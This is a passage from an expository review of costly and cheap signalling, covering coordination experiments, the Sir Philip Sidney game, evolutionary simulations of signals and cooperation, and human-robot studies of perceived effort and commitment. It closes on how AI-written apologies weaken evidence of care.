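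Dietrichson and Jochem's own model suggests why. Its agents think only one round ahead and remember only the previous round. Suppose a group is stuck at effort $a$, and one member is considering a message that calls for a higher effort $h$. Each unit of the group's lowest effort is worth $\alpha$ to each member, each unit of their own effort costs them $\beta$, and the message costs $c$. If $q$ is the probability that the message will bring the whole group up to $h$, it is worth sending when

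$$q\,\alpha(h-a) > \beta(h-a) + c$$

The left-hand side is the sender's expected gain, and the right-hand side is the sender's certain cost. With the payoffs from the nine-person experiment, $q$ must exceed 51% at the lower message cost and 54% at the higher one, so the exact cost of a message makes little difference. The main obstacle is that the sender has to believe everybody else will respond.

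Everyone following the message becomes much less likely as the group grows. If each person would follow it with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, a sender with one partner has a 90% chance of success. In a group of nine, the chance that all eight others follow is only 43%, so the sender should save the money. Each of the eight would have to be about 92% likely to follow before the message became worthwhile, even at the lower cost.

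This is also why a member of a large group can infer less from silence. When Bob is Ann's only partner, he can expect a paid message to change her mind, so his silence suggests that he didn't think he needed one. Someone in a group of nine may instead stay silent because a single message seems unlikely to work.

Free messages are different because people lose nothing by sending them. They can call for the highest effort, see what everyone else has called for, and still play safe if the others' messages are discouraging. Fehr (2011), in *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication*, tested this in groups whose members had good reason to doubt each other. People first played ten rounds of a weakest-link game in groups of three. Fehr then merged these into groups of six, usually combining a group that had done well with one that had done worse.

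Without messages, members of the less successful groups tried harder straight after the merger, but most of the merged groups drifted back to low effort. When Fehr gave them free messages, most reached the highest level, though some still failed. In the first round after the merger, about 31% of messages didn't match what the sender then did, and most of these promised more effort than the sender made. In the next round, people kept their word more often in groups that went on to succeed and less often in groups that failed.

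### Senders who pay too much

In contrast to the experiments described so far, Duffy, Hartwig and Smith (2013), in *Costly and discrete communication*, found that people communicated too much when they had to pay. The sender and receiver had identical interests in the outcome. The sender saw a secret number from -3 to 3, and the receiver had to guess it. The sender could send an empty message for free, or use one or two words, each either "High" or "Low". Both earned 100 points for a correct guess and fewer the further off it was, but only the sender paid for the words.

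The more points a sender loses per word, the shorter and less precise their messages should be. At 10 points a word, a sender who cares only about their own score should use a different message for each of the seven numbers. At 30 or 50 points, the sender should say "Low" for the two lowest numbers, "High" for the two highest and nothing for the three in the middle. At 96 points, the sender should use a word only for the lowest and highest numbers.

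The 48 participants did use fewer words as the price rose, as the senders in Leibfried and colleagues' cursor game had moved less when movement cost more. But they didn't cut back nearly enough. The difference between the two players' scores shows how many words senders bought:

| Price of a word | Words per message, predicted | Words per message, actual | Sender's points, predicted | Sender's points, actual | Receiver's points, predicted | Receiver's points, actual |
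|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 86 | 67 | 100 | 81 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 1.23 | 72 | 47 | 89 | 84 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 61 | 30 | 89 | 76 |
| 96 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 41 | -6 | 68 | 70 |

At the highest price, senders lost an average of 6 points a round. They could have avoided any loss by never using a word, and if the receiver had then made the best possible guess, the sender and receiver would each have earned about 39 points.

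Generosity could explain some of this, because a sender who also counts the receiver's points should buy more words. But at 96 points a word, senders bought 0.79 words per message, while the best plan for the pair uses 0.57. Together the pair earned 64 points, compared with 124 under that plan and 79 with no words at all. Duffy and colleagues had also tried to discourage generosity by showing senders how much more the receivers were earning.

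The difficulty of agreeing on what messages meant, as well as the price of words, limited precise communication. When words cost 10, senders bought about as many as predicted, yet receivers averaged 81 points instead of 100. Each pair had enough messages to name every number, but they had to work out for themselves whether "High Low" meant 1, 2 or something else. Pairs had more success with some numbers than with others, which suggests that some messages had a more obvious meaning.

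Senders in the guessing game probably overpaid partly because nobody else could write the message. In the market game either player could write, so each had a reason to wait for the other. A sender in the guessing game who saved the money might see the receiver guess wrong straight away, and people may notice that loss more than a steady expense.

### Changing who pays

If people send too few messages because each hopes somebody else will pay, an organisation can require everyone to send one. In Dietrichson and Jochem's model, this leads the group to the highest effort. People cannot save anything by keeping quiet, and every message costs the same, so they may as well send the most useful one. Dietrichson and Jochem report that compulsory messages also worked well in the nine-person experiment, where a large majority called for the highest effort and then made it.

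For pairs, the same rule could be wasteful. When messages cost 100 points in the stag hunt, players spent an average of about 11 points a round on them and still mostly coordinated. If every player had been required to send a message, each would have spent 100 points a round, half of the most they could gain by coordinating.

It's also easier to make people send a message than to make them write a clear one or read it carefully. In the effort model at the start of this section, a rule that held the speaker to full effort would lead the listener to make an effort of 0.75. They would understand each other three times out of four, and the speaker would get 0.25 and the listener 1.125. But Dewatripont and Tirole usually assume that the listener can't see how hard the speaker has tried, and a manager may not be able to either.

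If the listener can see the speaker's effort before deciding how closely to listen, a rule may be unnecessary. The speaker knows that the listener will put in three-quarters as much effort, so the speaker's payoff from effort $x$ is $0.25x^2$, which is highest at full effort. The result is the same as under the rule. Dewatripont and Tirole likewise find that both people try harder when the speaker's effort is visible first. The speaker still gets the smaller share, but otherwise both would get zero.

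An organisation can also choose one person to send the message, so that nobody waits for anyone else. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness tested a stag hunt in which one player sent a free message. When the sender chose the message before the action, pairs coordinated very well, while pairs without messages mostly failed. The game theorist Robert Aumann had argued that such a message shouldn't make any difference, because in his game a player who intends to play safe still wants the partner to take the risk, and so would send the same message as a player who intends to take it.

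A designated sender has to be believed, which is harder in a large group. In Dietrichson and Jochem's model, members weigh a leader's message against what the group did last time. If a unit of effort costs half of what it brings when everybody makes it, the leader's message needs only as much weight as one other member's behaviour in a pair, but as much as that of four and a half members in a group of nine. They also cite an experiment in which a leader's free messages helped groups of two but not groups of nine or ten. A person who knows they are the designated sender may also spend too much on sending, as the guessing game shows.

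Sharing the cost deals with free-riding more directly. If the players in the market game split the price of every message, each would pay 1.5 points for a 3-point message, whoever wrote it, and neither would have a reason to wait for the other to go first. In the effort model, full effort becomes stable if each person reimburses the other for more than a quarter of their costs. If they split all their costs equally, each behaves as if they were counting the pair's whole gain. A phone bill is easier to split than the effort of concentrating, because a partner can't reimburse effort that nobody can measure.

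An employer can pay part of the cost instead. Kriss and colleagues found that employees sent more messages and coordinated efficiently more often when they paid only a small share of the cost. They conclude that, under certain conditions, a firm does best to pay most, but not all, of the cost. A small charge probably discourages unnecessary messages, but it has to be low enough that people still send the useful ones.

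Even so, people have to realise that they need to communicate. Fehr let some of the merged groups vote on whether to have messages. If a group adopted them, every member would pay 20 points per round, so nobody could free-ride. This was less than the 30 points each person would gain if the whole group raised its effort by just one level. Fehr followed one randomly chosen member's ballot so that people couldn't learn anything from the result of the vote.

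Only 49 of the 96 voters wanted messages. Among those whose effort had been below the median at the end of the first part, 69% voted in favour, compared with 36% of those above it. People who had coordinated easily in a group of three seem to have expected the same in a group of six, even though Fehr had told them how badly their new partners had done. Most groups that went without messages failed to coordinate efficiently. When Fehr later offered some of the groups a second vote, most people stuck to their first choice, and only 28% voted for messages.

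## Whether costly signals last in evolving populations

The players in the stag hunt decided whether a message was worth paying for. Animals that inherit a way of signalling don't make that decision, nor do people who copy a habit without thinking. Such a way of signalling becomes more common only if those who use it do better on average than those who don't, however much it benefits the pair.

In the route example, success is worth 5 points to each agent, and the leader gives up 2 points to signal by taking the clear route. Suppose that members of a large population meet partners at random and lead half the time, and that a follower without a signal guesses right 70% of the time. A signal then gains the follower 1.5 points but leaves the leader 0.5 points worse off. If everybody signals, each member averages 0.5 points more per trip than if nobody did. A member who never signals while the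 others do averages 0.75 points more than if nobody did, because it gives up nothing when leading and still benefits from other leaders' signals. Never signalling therefore spreads until nobody signals and everyone has lost the 0.5-point gain.

Relatives can escape this trap because they tend to share habits. Biologists measure this tendency as *relatedness*, $k$, which is about a half for full siblings or for a parent and child. They add $k$ times a relative's success to an individual's own and call the total *inclusive fitness*. By this measure, the signalling habit spreads if $1.5 + 1.5k > 2$, or when $k$ is above a third.

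### Asking a relative for water

The standard model of signalling between relatives is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1991. It is named after a sixteenth-century statesman who, wounded in battle at Zutphen, gave his water to a comrade with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine". In *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, Bergstrom and Lachmann call the players Philip and Robert.

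Philip has the water, and whoever drinks it is sure to survive. Giving it away lowers Philip's chance of survival by $d$. Going without it lowers Robert's chance by $a$ if he is needy and by a smaller amount, $b$, if he is healthy. Only Robert knows whether he is needy. He can ask for the water, which costs him $c$ whether or not he gets it.

Philip does best to help a needy Robert and refuse a healthy one if $ka > d > kb$. A healthy Robert would gain $b$ from the water but lose $kd$ through the harm to Philip, so he stays quiet only if

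$$c \geq b - kd$$

A needy Robert still asks as long as $a - kd > c$. With $k = 0.5$, $d = 0.2$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$, asking must cost at least 0.2 to keep Robert honest.

If a healthy Robert would lose only 0.05 by going without the water, he has no reason to lie, because taking it would lose him 0.1 through Philip. He wouldn't ask even if asking were free, so a free signal can be both honest and stable. In general, the two are in conflict only when $b$ lies between $kd$ and $d/k$. With $d$ at 0.2, the range is 0.10 to 0.40 for siblings. It shrinks to between 0.18 and 0.22 at a relatedness of 0.9 and disappears at 1, where each values the other's survival as much as their own. Two people carrying a table to the same room have interests almost that closely aligned. Bergstrom and Lachmann note that the players needn't be related, since a mated pair also have a stake in each other's survival.

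### When both would be better off with silence

A costly signal can be honest and stable and still may not be worth having. If Robert is needy half the time and never asks for the water, Philip gains an expected 0.275 through Robert's survival by giving it to him and loses 0.2, so Philip always gives.

| Arrangement | Robert's survival | Philip's survival | Robert's inclusive fitness | Philip's inclusive fitness |
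|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert asks only when needy, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.275 |
| Robert never asks and Philip always gives | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.30 |

Robert and Philip both do better without the signal. Bergstrom and Lachmann attribute this to the signal's cost, which has to be as high as what a healthy Robert would gain by lying, however rarely he is healthy. If he were needy nine times out of ten, he would still lose 0.2 each time he asked, but the signal would save Philip's water only one time in ten. A rare type of signaller can therefore make honest signalling costly for all the others.

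Philip and Robert can't easily stop relying on requests, because Philip expects them and takes silence to mean that Robert is healthy. If Robert needed water but didn't ask, to save the cost of asking, he would go without. If Philip gave water without being asked, he would waste it whenever Robert was healthy.

In a version by Johnstone and Grafen, each player's chance of surviving without the water can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and Robert can vary how strongly he asks. Bergstrom and Lachmann show that honest signalling in this version leaves both players worse off than guesswork whenever relatedness is below 0.816. For siblings, the average signal costs Robert 0.063 and improves his prospects by only 0.036.

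A population may also never evolve honest costly signalling. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated 1,000 random versions of the game in which such signalling was stable, starting each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. In almost half of the versions, very few of those starting points led to honest costly signalling.

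Their populations settled much more often on low-cost signals that were only partly honest. For example, suppose Robert is needy 10% of the time and asking costs 0.05, a quarter of what full honesty requires. If every needy Robert asks and 44% of healthy ones do too, one request in five is genuine, and Philip does equally well on average whether he gives or refuses. If he grants a quarter of requests, a healthy Robert gains an average of 0.05 by asking, which equals the cost. Neither has a reason to change, and a request still doubles the probability that Robert is needy. When Kane and Zollman let populations use either a high-cost signal or a low-cost one, partial honesty was the more likely outcome in the vast majority of versions.

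In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had programs learn the game by trial and error. The programs in Robert's role most often learned not to ask, and those in Philip's role mostly gave anyway when relatedness was high enough. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game offers no incentive for honest signalling. Their experiments can't establish this, because in the cases they report, Robert was either always needy or never needy, so Philip had nothing to learn from a request.

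### Why signals between cooperators may shrink

If nobody gains by lying, a signal needs to be only costly enough for the partner to notice it. The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins predicted in 1984 that signals between parties with common interests would become low-cost "conspiratorial whispers". Where interests conflict, they expected an arms race between manipulative signallers and sceptical receivers that would make signals ever more costly.

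The route example shows how a signal could shrink. If a follower guesses right half the time, being understood is worth 2.5 points to the leader. The full detour takes away 2 points, leaving the leader 0.5 ahead. A detour of half the size takes away 1, and if followers notice it 90% of the time, the leader ends up 1.25 ahead. A slight swerve takes away only 0.5, but if followers notice it half the time, the leader gains 0.75. The half-sized detour therefore spreads. Followers who watch more closely then do better. Once they notice the slight swerve 90% of the time, it gains the leader 1.75 and replaces the half-sized detour. Some of the leader's saving comes from followers' closer watching, so the signal should stop shrinking when watching more closely takes more effort than it is worth.

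In *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Noble tested the prediction with game theory and simulations. The results suggested that signalling evolves only if it is in the interests of both parties. This fits the idea of cheap signals between cooperators better than the idea of an arms race between parties in conflict, since receivers who lose by responding to signals can stop responding.

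### Cost or trade-off

Zahavi's theory that a signal must be a handicap to be honest was controversial from the start. It gained support in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model and claimed that any trait which signals quality "must be a handicap". *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* recounts this history and is one of a group of papers that reject the claim. Another is *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, by Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023).

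A trade-off here means that a sender must give something up to signal, and that how much depends on the sender's condition. In the water game, only a healthy Robert is tempted to lie, so only his cost of asking has to reach 0.2. Asking might cost him that much because he would have to stop looking for food, whereas a needy Robert is too weak to look for food anyway. If asking costs a needy Robert nothing, requests are still honest and no one bears a cost, because a healthy Robert doesn't ask. In the example with equal chances of need and health, Robert's inclusive fitness rises from 1.20 to 1.30 and Philip's from 1.275 to 1.325. Philip now prefers honest requests to silence, but Robert still prefers silence because then he always gets the water.

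In Spence's model of hiring, even the more productive applicants bear the cost of their education. On the trade-off view, an honest sender may bear no cost, as in the microbial model in *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication*. Cooperating microbes in that model release a chemical signal at no cost as they cooperate, while liars bear a cost to produce the same chemical. Liars appeared only when signalling and responding both had very low costs, and even then they remained extremely rare.

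The evidence on whether real signals are costly is mixed. Kane and Zollman cite several studies that found no substantial cost, including work on crowing roosters and begging nestlings, and others that found a high one. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* adds to the evidence for low costs, although begging could still have other costs, such as attracting predators. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, point out that the classic models predict a single cost for honest begging only if that cost doesn't depend on the chick's condition. A low measured cost therefore counts against the classic prediction but fits both a trade-off and partial honesty.

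By the logic of the water game, the trade-off side is right, because the condition for honesty depends only on the cost a liar would face. Imposing a cost on every sender is one way to meet that condition. According to *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives*, cost-free signals can be stable and sometimes more efficient than costly ones, but they convey relatively little, especially when relatedness is low.

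The people carrying the table have no reason to mislead each other, so neither this dispute nor the finding that costly honest signalling can be worse than no signalling applies to them.

### Signals that attract exploiters

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, study signals that have no meaning to begin with, unlike a request in the water game, which either reveals need or doesn't. They build on a 2019 model by Salahshour. Each of 1,800 simulated agents can send any of 100 signals, which cost between 0 and 0.5 points. An agent inherits a tendency to send some signals more often than others, and a list of the signals it responds to by cooperating. In each generation, every agent plays one game with a random partner. Agents that score higher tend to leave more offspring, and occasional mutations change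 what an agent sends or how it responds.

Abolhasani and colleagues ran the model with the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the *snowdrift game*. Snowdrift is like the prisoner's dilemma, except that the best reply to a partner who defects is to cooperate.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect | Cooperation | Signals in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 0 and 5 | 1 each | Partial | Many, at various costs, with constant turnover |
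| Snowdrift | 3 each | 1 and 5 | 0 each | Partial | Many, at various costs, with constant turnover |
| Stag hunt | 5 each | 0 and 3 | 1 each | Nearly complete | A few, mostly cheap |

A signal's net payoff was a better predictor of how common it became than its cost was. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who cooperates instead of defecting is worth 3 points to a cooperator and 4 to a defector. Even the most costly signal therefore breaks even if it makes partners cooperate about 13 to 17 percentage points more often. Costs were low compared with these payoffs, so the model doesn't show that a signal with a high relative cost could spread.

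In the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, no signal draws cooperation for long. A new signal that happens to draw cooperation spreads because its senders do well. Defectors who send it do even better, so they make up a growing share of its senders. Agents that cooperate on seeing it then do worse than agents that don't, and the signal stops drawing cooperation. By then another signal, still too rare to have attracted many defectors, has begun to spread. At any given time, cooperation survives among agents using signals that few defectors have adopted yet, and the most common outcome is that one agent cooperates and the other defects.

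Simple equations show why this turnover matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. If a share $x$ of partners cooperate, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting changes its payoff by $-1-x$ in the prisoner's dilemma, $1-3x$ in snowdrift and $3x-1$ in the stag hunt. In snowdrift, cooperating is better when fewer than a third of partners cooperate. In the stag hunt, it is better when more than a third do, so cooperation reinforces itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better, and cooperation should die out if only average payoffs matter. It survived in the equations only when Abolhasani and colleagues gave rare signals a temporary advantage. They chose the size of that advantage for each game, so they showed that it would be enough to sustain cooperation, but not how large it really is.

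When agents could interact only with their neighbours on a grid, cooperation rose in both games that reward exploitation. Groups of neighbours who attached the same meaning to a signal gained by cooperating with each other.

The cycle of success and exploitation requires that agents can gain by exploiting a partner, so it doesn't carry over to partners who share a goal. The stag hunt is closer to their situation. An agent whose partner cooperates earns 5 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting, so there is no reason for an effective signal to stop working. The population mostly settled on low-cost signals, much as Krebs and Dawkins predicted.

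Receivers may also stop investing in their part of communication. In *Simulations of assortative matching*, Sobkowicz let agents choose their partners for a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators invested in being recognisable and in detecting defectors, while defectors invested in camouflage. When defectors were rare, cooperators who invested less in detection did better, so the ability to detect declined and well-camouflaged defectors could move in. In one run, the cooperators turned back several invasions, but a later one came when they had almost lost the ability to detect defectors. The defectors took over within 14 rounds and stayed in control. A leader who stops signalling to a follower who already understands runs a smaller risk than these cooperators did, because there are no defectors to take advantage.

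### Free signals and random exploration

Signals can go through a similar cycle even when they are free. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, placed 2,500 agents in networks where each had about four neighbours. An agent either sends a free cooperative signal or stays silent, then decides whether to give up some of its payoff to help its neighbour, and this decision can depend on whether the neighbour signalled. Most strategies also lose a small amount of payoff for reasoning, except for always signalling and helping, and never doing either.

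Agents usually update by copying a more successful neighbour. Occasionally they explore, which means that they adopt one of the eight possible strategies at random. The populations then went through a cycle:

1. Silent defectors dominate until exploration produces some agents that signal and help only others who signal. These do well in clusters.
2. Inside the clusters, agents that help everyone save the reasoning cost and replace them.
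3. Silent agents that refuse to help signallers, but do help other silent agents, exploit the unconditional helpers.
4. The clusters collapse and silent defectors return.

Cooperation was highest when agents explored about once in a thousand updates. With less exploration, populations spent long periods stuck in defection, and with much more, random changes broke up the clusters before they could grow. Exploration didn't help when reasoning greatly reduced an agent's payoff or the temptation to defect was strong. In the runs that Song and colleagues use to show the cycle, the temptation was very weak, since the recipient of help gained 51 times what the giver lost.

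Cooperation in Song and colleagues' model also depended on who met whom. When anyone could meet anyone, cooperation failed completely without exploration, and exploration barely raised it. In networks where a few agents had very many connections, cooperation was high without exploration, and exploration reduced it. Abolhasani and colleagues' agents met at random but still sustained partial cooperation. The models differ in many ways, but one reason may be that these agents could switch among 100 signals, while Song and colleagues' agents could only send one signal or stay silent.

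The cycle occurs even when signals are free, which suggests that successful signals stop working because of conflict rather than the cost of signalling. Song and colleagues' agents always save something by not helping, so the benefits of exploration don't carry over to partners with a common goal either. Such partners might still need some variation to discover a better signal, but the model doesn't test that.

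### Signals that only similar partners can read

Being clear can harm an agent even where nobody cheats, because it may reveal something that puts off a future partner. Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation via Covert Signaling*, assume a population that has already solved free-riding, so their results apply to cooperators. The members still differ in tastes and norms, and similar pairs work together better.

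An open signal reveals its sender's traits to everyone, so similar people like the sender and dissimilar people dislike the sender. Only similar people understand a covert signal, such as a joke that depends on shared knowledge. Even they sometimes miss it, but it never makes dissimilar people dislike the sender. Working with a partner who dislikes the sender is worth 0 to the sender. Working with a dissimilar partner who has no opinion of the sender is worth 1. Similarity adds $\alpha$, and liking adds $\beta$.

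Let $s$ be the chance that two people are similar, and $\gamma$ the chance that a similar person understands a covert signal, relative to an open one. If people have to work with whoever is at hand, covert signals spread when

$$\frac{1-s}{s} > \beta(1-\gamma)$$

The left-hand side is the odds of meeting someone dissimilar, whom an open signal might put off. The right-hand side is what covert signallers lose when similar people miss the signal and so don't come to like them. If half the population is similar and being liked adds 1, covert signals win even if similar people hardly ever understand them. If being liked adds 3 instead, covert signals win only if similar people understand them more than two-thirds as often as open ones. If 80% of people are similar and being liked adds 1, similar people have to understand covert signals more than three-quarters as often as open ones.

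Open signals do better when people can choose among a few possible partners, because they make it easier to find one who likes the sender. In one example, half the population is similar, similarity and liking each add 1, open signals reach 70% of people, and covert ones work 70% as well. With two partners to choose from, covert signals do better only if people have no choice at least 35% of the time. This threshold rises to 48% with five partners, then falls to 25% with ten and 2% with twenty. It falls because almost anyone with that many options can find a partner who likes them, so what matters is how they fare when they have no choice.

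Like the robot that hid its goal from a hostile observer, a covert signaller tries to be understood by only some observers. But it has no enemies, and hides its differences from people it may need to work with later. Smaldino and colleagues assume that those people never work out what the signal means. They report that letting some of them work it out makes little difference to the choice between open and covert signals, but that agents who send no signal can then sometimes take over the population.

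## Visible effort as evidence of commitment

When the leader carrying the table takes a longer path to show which room it is going to, the follower may also conclude that the leader cares about getting it there. The extra effort could then also benefit the leader by making the follower more willing to trust the leader with another job, or to keep going when this one gets tedious.

*The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice, 2016) distinguishes a commitment in the strict sense, which one person makes by giving another an assurance, from a *sense of commitment*, which needs no promise. People have this sense to the extent that they are moved by the belief that a partner expects them to contribute. In one example, two factory workers always smoke together on a balcony during their afternoon break. Neither has promised to come, but one will probably feel worse about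 missing a day if the other has to climb five flights of stairs to get there.

### Trusting a partner who takes the trouble

McEllin and Michael (2022), in *Sensorimotor communication fosters trust and generosity*, tested whether people trust and reward a partner more for making an effort to be clear. They ran three online experiments with 72 people each. A participant and a partner had to reach the same target, out of two on a screen, and both scored more points the sooner they got there. The partner knew which target was correct and appeared to drag a marker to it with a mouse, while the participant chose a target by pressing a key. Participants believed they were meeting twelve other people, one per round, but all the partners were programs.

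In some rounds the partner moved straight across the screen and turned towards the target only near the end. In others it curved towards the target from the start. People rated the curved path as more effortful, and it helped participants respond faster. To separate effort from usefulness, McEllin and Michael added rounds in which they told the participant the answer beforehand, so the participant didn't need the partner's help. The partner still curved early, and because participants believed it didn't know they had been told, it seemed to be making the same effort in good faith.

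After four trials with a partner, participants received 10 points. In the first experiment, they could give some of these to the partner, which measured generosity. In the other two experiments, they could invest some with the partner. The researchers would triple the investment, and the partner would decide how much to return, so the amount invested measured trust. In the third experiment, 90% of the participants' bonus supposedly depended on the investments and only 10% on the targets.

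The table gives the effects as Cohen's $d$, here the average difference divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | Useful signal compared with none | Unneeded signal compared with none | Useful signal compared with unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points given away | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Points invested | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.08, not significant |
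| Points invested, higher stakes | 0.68 | 0.67 | No significant difference |

Participants invested about as much after an unneeded signal as after a useful one, so trust seems to have depended on the effort and not on whether it helped. Generosity depended on both, and McEllin and Michael suggest people felt they owed something to a partner who had helped them.

The comparison has a weakness. Participants who received an unneeded signal also knew the target in advance, which made them much faster. No round combined this knowledge with a partner who didn't signal, so some of the extra trust might have come from the easier task. McEllin and Michael reply that if doing well made people cooperative, participants would have been most cooperative in these rounds, and they weren't. Success therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could still be part of it.

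A fourth experiment, with 64 people, tested whether the partner's signal had to be intentional to increase trust. Half saw the partner curve early for no visible reason except to be clear, and the others saw it curve to avoid an obstacle. The curve was equally informative in both cases, but it raised investment about three times as much when it looked intentional (0.54 versus 0.18 standard deviations). The difference was statistically significant, though these figures seem to use a different scale from those in the table. The accidental signal still increased trust a little, so people weren't responding only to the partner's intentions.

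These experiments show how people react to a partner's effort, but not whether that reaction is justified. The partners were programs, so the curve couldn't predict whether anyone would return the investment. Researchers would need to test that with pairs of real people in which some senders cared about the task more than others.

### Staying with a dull task

Székely and Michael (2018), in *Investing in Commitment*, studied effort that conveyed no information about what the partner would do. Participants played a version of the computer game *Snake* in which they steered left and right while a partner steered up and down. The apples the snake had to collect appeared more and more slowly, so each round grew more boring, and the participant decided when to end it. Before each round, the partner had to unlock the game by solving a captcha, a string of distorted characters. Easy captchas had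 three characters and took 4 seconds, while hard ones had twelve and took 16.

Participants who thought their partner was a person they had just met played for an average of 85.5 seconds after a hard captcha and 78.3 seconds after an easy one ($d$ = 0.475). In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the partner was in fact an algorithm, and they played for almost the same time after hard and easy captchas (99.1 and 98.1 seconds). This makes it less likely that people in the first experiment played longer merely because they had waited longer. In a third experiment, participants solved the captchas themselves and played no longer after hard ones, so a general reluctance to waste effort doesn't seem to explain the first result either.

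The evidence is suggestive but thin. Each experiment had only 26 people, and a significant result in one but not in another doesn't establish that the two differ. Székely and Michael also excluded anyone who didn't finish at least 16 of the 20 rounds in time. Many of these people had probably persisted the longest, so the result may not hold for very patient players.

Chennells and Michael (2018), in *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity are boosted by perception of a partner's effort*, found a similar effect in a task where both partners had to work for a shared reward. People persisted longer and earned more points when they thought their partner had tried hard.

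More recent evidence is weaker. In *True grit*, Székely, McEllin and colleagues (2026) used the same captchas before a monotonous attention task, and predicted that people would slow down more after a mistake if their partner had worked hard. Two tests planned in advance found no effect among the 29 people analysed. An unplanned analysis did find one, but it was tiny and came from treating thousands of responses by those 29 people separately. The researchers also acknowledge that a longer captcha is harder as well as more effortful, so people in all these studies may have been responding to the difficulty.

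In *The fruits of our labour*, McEllin, Felber and Michael (2022) tested more directly whether people draw conclusions about a partner's willingness. Each of 56 people tried to drum in time with two partners, one who adapted to them and one who didn't. Both partners were in fact the same confederate of the researchers, who could hear the participant in only one case. Half the participants believed both partners could hear them, so a partner who failed to adapt seemed unwilling. The rest believed neither could, so the same failure seemed unavoidable. Participants then tapped a space bar to earn points for each partner, for as long as they liked.

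| What participants believed | Taps for the adaptive partner | Taps for the unadaptive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partners could hear them | 256 | 203 |
| Partners could not hear them | 235 | 217 |

People favoured the adaptive partner in both groups, but the gap was about three times as large when they thought the other partner could have adapted. So they take into account what a partner could have done as well as how easy the partner is to drum with.

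### Effort from a robot

Michael and Salice approach commitment towards robots by asking how people behave instead of what people would say they believe. This sidesteps the objection that robots can't commit because they only do what they are programmed to do. A man who picks up a ball while tidying may feel obliged to play fetch because his dog now expects it, even if he would deny having promised the dog anything.

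In *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, Székely, Powell and colleagues repeated the *Snake* experiment with another 26 people. Participants watched videos of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, practising the game and believed they were playing with it over the internet, but their partner was again a program. They played for 83.5 seconds after a hard captcha and 74.0 after an easy one ($d$ = 0.54). People had shown no such difference when they knew their partner was an algorithm, so their beliefs about the partner may matter more than its actual nature.

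Székely and colleagues suggest that a robot might have the same effect by choosing a legible movement that isn't the best for itself. They didn't test this, and results with a physically present robot have been less encouraging. In Vignolo, Powell and colleagues' *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, 35 people and an iCub robot took turns teaching each other. The robot taught sequences of five movements. When someone made a mistake, it repeated the sequence either more slowly, to help them, or faster, as if impatient. The people taught the robot words by drawing letters in the air, and usually had to repeat them because the robot said it hadn't understood. Vignolo and colleagues predicted that people would slow down more for a robot that had slowed down for them.

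Overall, they didn't. During the first half of the experiment, people slowed down however the robot behaved. In the second half, people whose robot had gone from hurried to patient kept slowing down, while those whose robot had gone from patient to hurried stopped. Vignolo and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to changes in a robot's effort. This is a reasonable reading, but it is a weaker claim than their paper's title, and most of their follow-up comparisons between conditions were not significant. The study was also too small to detect a small effect reliably. Since the task and the measure were both new, it doesn't refute the *Snake* result, but it gives little reason to expect that a robot's effort will generally make people try harder.

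Székely and colleagues describe cues of effort as a potentially low-cost way for designers to make people more patient with robots. But in their experiment the robot's effort was only a progress display, which the researchers could have set to any length. If an indifferent machine can look hard-working without doing any extra work, its apparent effort is not evidence that it will be a good partner. People who find this out may stop responding to apparent effort, as receivers in the evolutionary models stopped responding to signals that defectors had copied.

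### What effort can prove

Effort is evidence of commitment only if an uncommitted partner would be less likely to make it. Suppose that someone receives a long, thoughtful apology from a friend, having thought there was a 50% chance that the friend still cared about the friendship. If 80% of friends who care would write such an apology and only 20% of those who don't, the apology raises the chance to

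$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%$$

Now suppose an AI model can write the apology in a few seconds. Perhaps 95% of friends who care send one, but so do 80% of those who don't. The same apology then raises the chance that the friend cares from 50% to only 54%.

If no apology comes, the chance falls to 20% in both cases. But only one friend in eight now sends nothing, compared with half before, so the recipient learns about 0.04 bits on average instead of 0.28. People may have to keep sending apologies that prove almost nothing, because not sending one still counts against them.

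Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, argue that AI could weaken many kinds of evidence in this way. They use *mental proof* to mean an action people take to show something about their own minds that others can't observe, such as what they value or understand. It may be a costly signal, which someone who cared less wouldn't find worthwhile, or it may demonstrate knowledge, because only someone who understood the matter could have produced it. A good apology does both. It takes thought, which suggests that the writer values the relationship, and it describes the harm accurately, which suggests that the writer knows what to avoid next time.

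People have limited attention, so time spent working out how a friend feels is time they can't spend on something else. A fluent and accurate apology can therefore show that its sender made an effort and understood the harm. If AI does the thinking, the apology no longer shows either.

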